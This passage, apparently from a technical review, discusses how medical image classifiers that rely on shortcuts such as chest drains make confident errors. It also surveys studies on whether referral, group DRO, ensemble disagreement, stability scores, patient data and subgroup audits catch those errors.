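| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap was almost twice as large at the unfamiliar hospital. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080.

A gap in AUC does not prove that a network relies on drains, because the collapses that doctors drain may also be larger and easier to see. Neither study measured whether the missed cases were confident errors.

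The problem persists in newer models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images and text together, and all but one detected collapsed lungs better when the patient had a drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of one such model. The classifiers' AUC was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without.

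This small gap doesn't contradict the earlier ones. Pedersen and colleagues calculated AUC separately for patients with and without drains, so a network that recognised nothing but drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups. They also found the classifier overconfident, slightly less so for patients with drains. However, they averaged confidence over right and wrong predictions, and three of the five images they examined closely had a drain but were labelled "no drain".

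### Referral helps some groups more than others

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested what happens to such patients when a system refers the cases it is least confident about. They used five datasets with known shortcuts. The only medical one, CheXpert-device, contains 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The shortcut is the presence of a support device, such as the chest tubes doctors use to drain the fluid.

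The researchers made this shortcut stronger than it is in the full collection by selecting training images so that the labels for effusion and device matched in 90% of cases, meaning most patients with an effusion had a device and most without an effusion did not. Of the 112,100 training images, only 5,467 showed an effusion without a device. This was the smallest of the four groups, and classification accuracy tended to be lowest for it. It is also the most important group clinically, because these patients' effusions may be undiagnosed and untreated.

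Jones and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and tested two confidence scores, the softmax baseline and a score from Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout score was high when the probability of the predicted class varied little over 10 passes. Unlike the dropout scores in the main medical benchmarks, it measures disagreement between passes.

On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the system referred more cases. The worst group did not benefit in the same way:

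- On CheXpert-device, its accuracy first rose a little and then fell as coverage decreased. The results at very low coverage are noisy because few predictions remain.
- On a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the worst group tended to be blond men, its accuracy fell as coverage decreased.
- On a language task, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system referred half of the cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

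The dropout score did slightly worse than softmax. On CheXpert-device, it gave the worst group a much smaller improvement.

To judge whether referral treats groups equally, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference accepts as many right and as many wrong predictions as the real system, but chooses them at random from all groups. If *a* is a group's accuracy without referral, its accuracy under the reference is

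*a* · TPR / (*a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the shares of right and wrong predictions that the system accepts overall. Suppose a system accepts 80% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. The reference would raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 71%, and another group's from 95% to 97%. No hospital could use the reference, because it requires the right answers, but it shows what referral would achieve if it worked equally well for everyone.

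For the worst group, the real systems did worse than the reference on all five datasets with both confidence scores. Referral mainly helped the groups on which the classifier already performed well.

### Why a group's accuracy can fall

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin distribution. For a two-class task, they convert the probability *p* of the predicted class into a confidence:

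*c* = ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This confidence is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0.88, and it ranks predictions exactly as the softmax baseline does. The margin is *c* for a right prediction and −*c* for a wrong one, so a confident error has a large negative margin. (The margin between two logits in the stability checks is a different quantity, which does not depend on the right answer.)

At a threshold *τ*, the system accepts right predictions with margins of at least *τ* and wrong ones with margins of −*τ* or lower. If *F*(*x*) is the share of margins up to *x*, the accuracy among accepted predictions is

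*A*(*τ*) = (1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (1 − *F*(*τ*) + *F*(−*τ*))

The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy without referral | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Share accepted at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 38% |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 38% |

For the last group, the predictions that pass the threshold are less reliable than the full set, although referral still reduces the number of silent failures. Without referral, the system would get 69 of 100 such patients wrong and 31 right. At a threshold of 1, it accepts 31 of the wrong predictions and only 7 of the right ones.

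Accuracy rises with the threshold as long as the system loses wrong predictions proportionally faster than right ones. If *f* is the density of the margins, this means

*f*(−*τ*) / *F*(−*τ*) ≥ *f*(*τ*) / (1 − *F*(*τ*))

The left side is the rate at which a small increase in the threshold removes the remaining wrong predictions, and the right side is the same rate for correct predictions. Among patients whom the classifier usually gets wrong, most errors may lie far above the threshold while the few correct predictions lie just above it. Raising the threshold then removes the correct predictions first.

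The theorem applies to margins that are symmetric around their mean and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of *F* is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions and some distributions with two peaks satisfy both conditions. For such margins, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if at least half of the predictions are right without referral, and never increases it if fewer than half are. The theorem can apply both to all patients together and to one group separately, so average accuracy can rise while that group's accuracy falls.

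A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still end up less accurate than the reference. Suppose the group makes up 5% of patients and has a mean margin of 0.5, while the rest have a mean margin of 1. A threshold of 1 raises the group's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.82, compared with 0.90 under the reference. Jones and colleagues prove that if the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's, but shifted lower, its accuracy does not exceed the reference at any threshold. The margins on CheXpert-device came close to this pattern.

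They also derive a condition that a worst group with an accuracy above 50% must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold:

*f*(0) of the others / *f*(0) of the worst group ≤ error rate of the others / error rate of the worst group

The left side compares how common borderline predictions are, because the system refers these first. If the classifier is wrong about 40% of the worst group and 5% of the others, the density of predictions near zero confidence must be at least eight times as high in the worst group as in the others. Ambiguous images could produce such a concentration, but a shortcut that makes the classifier confident in its errors moves those predictions away from zero.

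The theorem does not fully explain the results on CheXpert-device. The worst group there had an accuracy above 50% without referral, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. Jones and colleagues leave open why its accuracy rose and later fell. They also take the margins as given and do not show which shortcuts or training methods produce them.

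### Training for the worst group

Since large differences in accuracy make it harder for the worst group to benefit from referral, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce them during training. They used group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss in the group where it is highest:

Loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

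In the drain example, the network that recognises only drains has an average cross-entropy of only 0.13 over all 1,000 patients, but 3.8 over the 20 untreated patients. Group DRO is designed to reduce the second figure. A network that gave every patient a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 in every group, so it would score better under group DRO than the network that relies on drains, even though its predictions carry no information.

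Group DRO produced similar accuracies in all groups and made the groups' margin distributions more alike. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as the reference, although a small gap remained on CheXpert-device. Group DRO training on that dataset also used a lower learning rate and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) than ordinary training, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

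Group DRO requires group labels for the training images but not for new patients. Developers can provide these labels for a shortcut they know about, such as a support device, but not for a subgroup that nobody has noticed.

Choosing the wrong groups is another risk. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that performed differently for men and women. The two sexes differed in how often they had chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as shortcuts. The gap disappeared once researchers balanced the test images for these objects. A developer who had grouped the training images only by sex would not have labelled the actual cause.

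Group DRO has had mixed results on chest X-rays since then. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) tested it on VinDr-CXR, a collection with many rare findings. The rate of missed disease was 55% in the worst age group, compared with 82% after ordinary training, and 62% for the worse-served sex, compared with 71%. With only 1,500 test images, the confidence intervals overlap widely. The calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.044. Changing only the cut-offs of another network in the study produced a larger drop in missed disease for the worse-served sex, from 51% to 16%, though catching more disease this way normally causes more false alarms. The study did not test referral.

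### Later medical studies disagree

In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) partly confirmed the findings on referral. They trained networks to sort mammograms from 33 clinical sites into four levels of breast density, then excluded the least certain cases. They measured performance with kappa (agreement beyond chance). The table gives the average difference in kappa between pairs of racial groups and between pairs of scanner types.

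| Cases excluded | Race, softmax | Race, dropout variance | Scanner, softmax | Scanner, dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 25% | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0.040 |

Excluding a quarter of the cases by softmax confidence raised overall kappa but widened both gaps. Dropout variance narrowed the scanner gap.

The averages for each scanner suggest why. The rarest scanners, which supplied 2.5% of the cases, had the lowest kappa (0.55, compared with 0.66 for the most common type), yet softmax gave their images the highest average confidence. Dropout variance was correctly highest for these images, but it was lowest for the second-rarest type, even though that type also had a poor kappa.

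Jones and colleagues found dropout slightly worse than softmax. The difference may depend on the kind of group. Dropout's passes can disagree on images from an unfamiliar scanner, but a familiar shortcut may lead them all to the same wrong answer. Neither study tested this explanation, and Lu and colleagues did not establish that race or scanner type acted as a shortcut.

Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, found nearly the opposite on skin lesions. They divided patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of an ensemble of networks with dropout. With ordinary training, filtering out uncertain predictions raised accuracy in both age groups and narrowed the gap between them. The classifier made more errors in one group, but those predictions usually had high uncertainty.

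The two remedies tested did not work well with filtering. Training on equal numbers from each age group reduced the initial gap but lowered accuracy, and the gap grew as more cases were filtered out. With group DRO, the gap in overall accuracy also grew slightly, although it shrank for some common lesion types.

This study suggests that group DRO does not always make referral fairer, but it does not refute the result on CheXpert-device. Age is not a shortcut in the way a chest tube is. Jones and colleagues also defined groups by both the shortcut and the diagnosis, so their training could target untreated effusions specifically. Mehta and colleagues grouped patients only by age, and a model can misclassify a rare lesion type within a large age group without raising the group's average loss much.

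Outside medicine, *FairlyUncertain* (2024) reports that withholding uncertain predictions lowers the overall error rate but unpredictably changes the balance of outcomes between demographic groups. That balance depends partly on how often each group receives a positive prediction, so it can change even when errors do not.

### Different methods miss the same lesions

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, give reasons to doubt that a different confidence score would catch the errors that softmax misses. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, DUQ and two other methods on skin-lesion images from 18 sources, using the entropy of each method's prediction as its uncertainty score.

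Referral worked well on average. When the deep ensemble referred the most uncertain 20% of cases, the error rate fell from 7.4% to 2.5%. On the 5,920 test images, that means about 440 errors without referral and 120 with it.

The researchers then sorted the images by how many of the other four methods misclassified them. Average entropy rose with the number of methods that failed, but fell again for images that all four misclassified, where overconfidence was greatest. Some of these images may be mislabeled, in which case the confident predictions were correct. But a real error that all the methods make confidently would not be flagged for referral, whichever method the hospital chose.

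The methods also largely agreed on which images were uncertain. For separating malignant from other lesions, the rank correlations between their entropies ranged from 0.54 to 0.91. All five used the same basic network design and training data, so they are probably more alike than methods built on different networks would be.

In the study by Koole and colleagues, nearly all the non-malignant lesions with very low entropy, meaning high confidence, had a measurement marker beside them. This suggests that the networks treated the marker as a sign of a harmless lesion. A malignant lesion that a clinician had thought worth measuring could therefore be classified as harmless with high confidence, which would be a silent failure. Koole and colleagues did not count how often this happened.

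Images from one Australian hospital had a white background, while those from the other sources had a black one. Every method had its lowest accuracy and highest average entropy on the white-background images. Replacing the white with black in 16 of them lowered the entropy, so the background probably contributed to the uncertainty. Referral has a good chance of catching errors when a feature makes the network uncertain, but not when the network has learned to associate that feature with one class.

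### Scores without a test on shortcut groups

The only published test of this kind on medical images with a labelled shortcut used CheXpert-device and covered the softmax baseline and the spread of dropout predictions. On that two-class task, entropy and DOCTOR should miss the same errors as softmax if the cut-off is 0.5.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for these scores:

- deep ensembles, SWAG and the Laplace approximation
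- ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, and the Deep Gamblers reserve
- TrustScore, the Mahalanobis distance and DUQ

The comparison by Bernhardt and colleagues includes most of them, but it reports results for whole datasets, which can hide failures in a small group. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) also reports whole-dataset results. It tested softmax and ensembles on photographs of birds with the background as a shortcut. On images like the training data, the ensemble could accept 89% of cases and remain 99% accurate. On the test set, where the shortcut was less reliable, it could accept only 26%. These averages do not show which birds the ensemble misclassified with high confidence.

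An ensemble might do better than a single network if its members learned different features, and Wimmer and colleagues observed strong disagreement between members trained on data with shortcuts. But if every member relies on the drain, averaging them does not help. Distance scores have a similar limit, because they can separate an untreated collapsed lung from a healthy one only if the network's features still contain information about the lung.

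Some of the labels for such a test already exist. NEATX, a set of manual annotations that Pedersen and colleagues used, records whether each of 3,709 X-rays with a collapsed lung shows a chest drain. With these labels, a benchmark could report how many untreated collapses each score leaves among the accepted predictions.

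## Signals other than confidence for finding those errors

When a network is confidently wrong because of a shortcut, its predicted probability does not reveal the error. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in other networks' predictions, in how the network's output changes when the image is altered slightly, and in patient data. Some of these signals can flag a single image, as a referral system must. Others only identify groups of patients with many errors, and they require correct labels.

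### Disagreement between networks

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether networks that learn shortcuts disagree with one another, using handwritten digits rather than medical images. The 10,000 training images showed the digits 1 to 9 in three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), and in the strongest version each class had its own colour. Three small networks, trained separately, then classified uncoloured zeros, which were absent from the training images. Each network was almost certain of its answer, but the three chose different classes for nearly every zero, so mutual information, the measure of disagreement, was close to its maximum. Networks trained without the colours rarely disagreed so completely, although their training images also contained no zeros.

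The networks learned little about shape from the coloured digits. They correctly classified only 41% of uncoloured digits from the familiar classes, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The rule they learned does not cover images without colour, so each network assigns these images a class by chance.

Mutual information would not flag an untreated collapsed lung, however, if every member of the ensemble relied on chest drains. The absence of a drain is a familiar sign of "no collapse", so every member would give a probability of collapse of about 0.02, and the mutual information would be 0. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that all the networks may rely on the same shortcut. When they replaced the coloured digits with a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks disagreed less, and their predictions began to converge again as training continued.

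Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested disagreement as an error signal in medical imaging in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, though they did not design the test around shortcuts. They used five networks to check a commercial product for detecting bleeding on head CT scans. The product outputs only yes or no, so a hospital has no softmax score to use. The table shows the results for 2,919 scans.

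| | Product right | Product wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Referring every scan with any disagreement would send 45% of the scans to a radiologist and catch 77% of the errors. The other 138 errors would be missed because all five networks agreed with the product's answer. Probably 117 of these were missed haemorrhages, because the paper's breakdown of cases matches the number of scans with bleeding only if "negative" refers to the product's answer. Most of the unanimous errors involved very faint bleeding or something that looked like bleeding. The five networks had different designs but were trained on the same collection of scans. Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

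### Stability of an image's features

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, propose a score for single X-rays that needs no labels. They rotate each X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and pass all the versions through RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, which describes an image with 768 numbers. The score adds up how far these numbers move:

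*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*z*ₜ − *z*₀‖

where *z*₀ describes the original image and *z*ₜ a rotated one. Using cut-offs from validation images, they divided 42,918 test images from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, into four groups of about equal size. They then tested three classifiers on four findings.

The least stable quarter had the highest average confidence, but its recall (the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier detects) was about 0.25 to 0.30 lower than in the more stable groups. Shu and colleagues conclude that the score identifies overconfident failures that ordinary confidence scores miss.

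Their other figures do not support this conclusion well. The table compares the most and least stable quarters for the classifier built on RAD-DINO. The AUC measures diagnostic performance, and the values for the most stable quarter are matched for how common the finding is.

| Finding | Confidence, finding present (most / least stable) | Confidence, finding absent (most / least stable) | AUC (most / least stable) |
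|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.85 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.94 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.93 |

Confidence is higher only for patients without the finding, for whom a confident prediction is usually right. For patients with the finding, average confidence is about the same or slightly lower. That average also combines detected and missed cases, so we can't tell from it whether the missed cases were confident errors.

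The higher AUC means that the classifier separates patients with and without the finding better in the least stable quarter. Recall is low there largely because the cut-off is 0.5 for everyone. If the classifier's outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, detecting 80% of the patients with fluid in the lungs would cause false alarms for about 33% of the other patients in the most stable quarter, but only about 9% in the least stable.

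The published averages allow a rough estimate of the total error rate for fluid around the lungs. Judging from average confidence over all images, about 33% of images in the most stable quarter show the finding, compared with 7% in the least stable. About 55% of positive predictions are right in both quarters, so roughly 28% of all predictions are wrong in the most stable quarter and 6% in the least stable. Shu and colleagues suggest accepting the more stable half automatically and referring the least stable quarter, along with any low-confidence predictions. By this estimate, the X-rays referred for low stability would contain far fewer errors than the most stable quarter, which would be accepted.

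Shu and colleagues tested whether the recall gap arises because the finding is rarer in the least stable quarter. They resampled the other groups to the same frequency, and the gap remained. But recall counts only patients who have the finding, so changing how many others are in the sample should hardly affect it. Differences between the patients are a more serious alternative explanation. Those in the least stable quarter are 11 years younger on average (54 compared with 65), and their disease may be milder or look different. Shu and colleagues argue that demographics cannot fully explain the gap, but they do not compare patients of the same age.

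The paper reports no failure AUROC for this score or for softmax. Earlier stability checks mostly repeated information in the softmax score, but they measured changes in a classifier's own output, so they do not show whether a separate network's features could add information.

### What a single prediction relies on

A more direct approach is to look for the shortcut itself. Chapagai and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and measured how strongly these parts were concentrated in the chest. The idea is that a network influenced by a label in the corner of the X-ray is probably not relying on signs of disease. But a network that relies on a chest drain could pass this check, because the drain lies inside the region they drew around the lungs and heart. This concentration measure is the score that did barely better than guessing for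 the typical finding in Hanoi.

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang et al., 2026) examines classifiers that read an image together with text. Its method makes small edits to both until the prediction changes, then calculates how much each contributed. It flags a prediction if this balance is unusual for the classifier.

In their chest X-ray test, they added a hospital marker to 6% of 2,182 training cases, always with the label "abnormal". The classifier learned to follow the marker even when the other evidence pointed to a normal X-ray. The image usually accounted for 19% of the contribution, but this rose to 78% when the classifier followed the marker. The method flagged every such case with no false alarms.

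The test used at most ten cases with the marker and ten without, so the perfect result is very uncertain. A marker in 6% of cases also stands out more than a drain that appears with most collapsed lungs. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected, because relying on them is then normal for the classifier. Each case takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, which suits occasional checks better than routine use. Hasić and colleagues leave open whether the method catches confident errors that uncertainty scores miss.

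*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares two copies of a network, one trained on ordinary medical images and one on images with an artificial shortcut, by measuring confidence after each layer. When the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole image, the second copy was overconfident in its earliest layers. When it was a small local mark, which is more like a drain, the overconfidence appeared only in later layers. The comparison describes the network as a whole, and it requires a copy trained without the shortcut, which nobody has if the shortcut is unknown.

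### Patient data

Hospitals often have information about a patient that the classifier isn't given. *CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether such information predicts errors. It compared the predictions of ten of the best models from a public CheXpert competition with radiologists' labels for five findings on 700 chest X-ray studies.

Researchers fitted 50 statistical models to predict errors, one for each combination of classifier and finding. The patient's age was a significant predictor in 24 of them. In a separate analysis of other findings on the X-ray, support devices were a significant predictor in nine, with four for fluid around the lungs, three for an enlarged heart and two for consolidation. Chance would produce two or three significant results out of 50. But the estimates were too uncertain to establish whether devices generally made errors more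 or less likely, so the result does not confirm the pattern seen with chest drains.

Chen and colleagues then trained scorers on the models' outputs and patient data (age, sex and the views taken, but not support devices). The table gives the failure AUROC, averaged over the models and findings.

| Information used | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|
| Patient data only | 0.595 |
| Distance of the output from the cut-off | 0.751 |
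| Patient data and the output, with a trained scorer | 0.881 |

Patient data may account for little of the gain from 0.751 to 0.881. The second row uses a fixed rule, while the third uses a scorer trained on past errors. Suppose the cut-off for a rare finding is 0.20. Outputs of 0.15 and 0.25 are equally far from it, so the fixed rule gives them the same score. But most predictions at 0.25 could be false alarms, while nearly all those at 0.15 could be right. A trained scorer can learn this from the output alone. Chen and colleagues did not test a scorer trained only on the output, which would have shown how much the patient data added.

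Reversing the predictions most likely to be wrong improved the F1 score by an average of only 0.002 across the five findings. The F1 score combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are right.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Age and sex may not be what causes a classifier to fail. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, let an algorithm form the groups. It describes each image by features from CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, and by the classifier's output. It then sorts the images into 15 groups by maximising

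Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*j*) · *P*(*z*ᵢ | *j*) · *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

where *z*ᵢ stands for the features of image *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ for the classifier's output and *j* for a group. A larger *γ* gives the output more influence. The algorithm learns the groups from validation images and can assign a new image to one of them without knowing the right answer. Labels come in afterwards, when the researchers measure how accurate the classifier is in each group.

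The first test of the method used X-rays with two artificial shortcuts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. The method received no information about either shortcut, but it separated the X-rays with one, both or neither, and its accuracy estimates for these groups were close to the true figures. An audit based only on the lines missed the larger accuracy gaps that the tag caused.

In detecting enlarged hearts on real X-rays from CheXpert, the search found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most were near 90%. On skin lesions, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with 5% accuracy. With so few malignant lesions, nearly all these errors must be false alarms.

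Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined the X-ray groups more closely in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, using 22,281 test images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups, compared with about 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, race and type of view.

The worst group shows why such results need careful interpretation. In this group, the classifier called almost every image positive, detecting 98% of the enlarged hearts but recognising only 2% of the normal ones. Its accuracy of 61% is therefore just the share of patients in the group who had an enlarged heart. Because the algorithm uses the classifier's output to form groups, it can group images that have similar outputs but little else in common. Bissoto and colleagues found no patient or image characteristic that explained this group.

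Another poorly performing group contained many patients with pacemakers. The researchers retrained the classifier with group DRO, using membership in this group as the label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for enlarged and normal hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. That test used only 200 images, so the improvement may be due to chance. The original classifier also scored 70% on the whole test set, so pacemaker patients may not have been at a disadvantage.

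In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) added radiology reports and technical data about the image. They trained small networks on MIMIC-CXR with known faults, 100 times for each type of fault, and checked whether the search found the affected images. The table gives the share of the ten most typical images in the best group that had the characteristic behind the fault. The last row gives the share of all wrong predictions that had this characteristic, without a search.

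| Information used | Support devices as a shortcut | Too few side views in training |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Technical data | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| No search | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Technical data worked best for side views because the data record the view directly. Support devices were much harder to isolate, although words such as "tube" and "line" stood out in the reports and technical data of the affected images. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported only the best of up to five groups in each run, and a hospital would not know which group was best. This version uses the right answers both to form the groups and to judge them, so it cannot assign a new patient to a group.

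### Unusual images are not always worse

Halimi and colleagues group X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without using the classifier. They put any group with fewer than ten images into a common set of outliers. The table shows how the classifier's AUC on these outliers differed from its AUC on the full test set. All three collections in the table come from hospitals that supplied no training images.

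| Finding | PadChest (Spain) | MIMIC-CXR (US) | NIH ChestX-ray14 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | −0.072 | −0.190 | −0.021 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | +0.043 | −0.209 | −0.041 |
| Fluid around the lungs | +0.036 | −0.127 | −0.190 |

The classifier did worse on the outliers in seven of the nine tests and better in two. In the NIH collection, its AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.645 on the outliers, but between 0.82 and 0.87 in every group defined by age, sex or view. Two established detectors of unusual images were less consistent. The classifier had a lower AUC on the outliers from one detector in five tests and on those from the other in six.

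A hospital can measure this balance as soon as an X-ray arrives, so the signal can flag single cases. But it shows only that the image is unusual. For two of the three findings in the Spanish collection, a hospital that referred the outliers would have reviewed images on which the classifier ranked patients better than average. On images from the training hospital, the outliers were not markedly different from the rest. A hospital would need its own labelled images to find out whether the classifier does worse on its outliers. The study also measures only AUC, which does not show how many of the errors were confident.

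### From an audit to a referral rule

An audit compares predictions with the correct labels, which are not available for new patients. A hospital can still use an audit to find in advance the groups where the classifier performs poorly, then assign each new image to a group without needing its label. Bissoto and colleagues (2026) propose that specialists review all patients in the groups with poor results, but they do not test this.

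One example from the audit is a group that includes many men with a high body mass index, in which the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Its accuracy there was 89%, slightly better than the 87% for the whole test set, because most of these patients had normal hearts. A benchmark that counts all errors equally would therefore give no reason to refer this group to a radiologist. The audit does give a reason, but if 8% of the group have an enlarged heart, a radiologist would have to read 1,000 X-rays to find the 72 enlarged hearts that the classifier missed.

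Combining the audit with the confidence score could reduce the work required. In the drain example, suppose there are now 10,000 patients and the network also uses the visible edge of a collapsed lung, which appears in half of the X-rays with a collapse and in 5% of the others. The table shows the results if the network's probabilities are accurate.

| X-ray | Number | Prediction | Confidence | Errors |
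|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, visible edge | 405 | Collapse | 0.99 | 5 false alarms |
| Drain, no visible edge | 495 | Collapse | 0.81 | 95 false alarms |
| No drain, visible edge | 545 | No collapse | 0.82 | 100 missed collapses |
| No drain, no visible edge | 8,555 | No collapse | 0.99 | 100 missed collapses |

Suppose radiologists have time to review 545 X-rays. If the system refers the least confident predictions first, the radiologists receive all 495 X-rays with a drain and no visible edge, and only 50 from the next group. They correct 95 false alarms and find about nine missed collapses. If an audit has shown that the network misses collapses in patients without drains, the hospital can set a stricter threshold for those patients. The radiologists then find 100 missed collapses in 545 reviews.

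The two rules catch almost the same number of errors, 104 and 100, so failure AUROC and AUGRC, which count all errors equally, would not show the benefit. The second rule also needs a reliable way to recognise a drain in each new X-ray. Neither rule finds the other 100 missed collapses, which have no drain and no visible edge. The network gives those predictions a confidence of 0.99. To catch them by referral, a hospital would have to review all 8,555 X-rays in that row.
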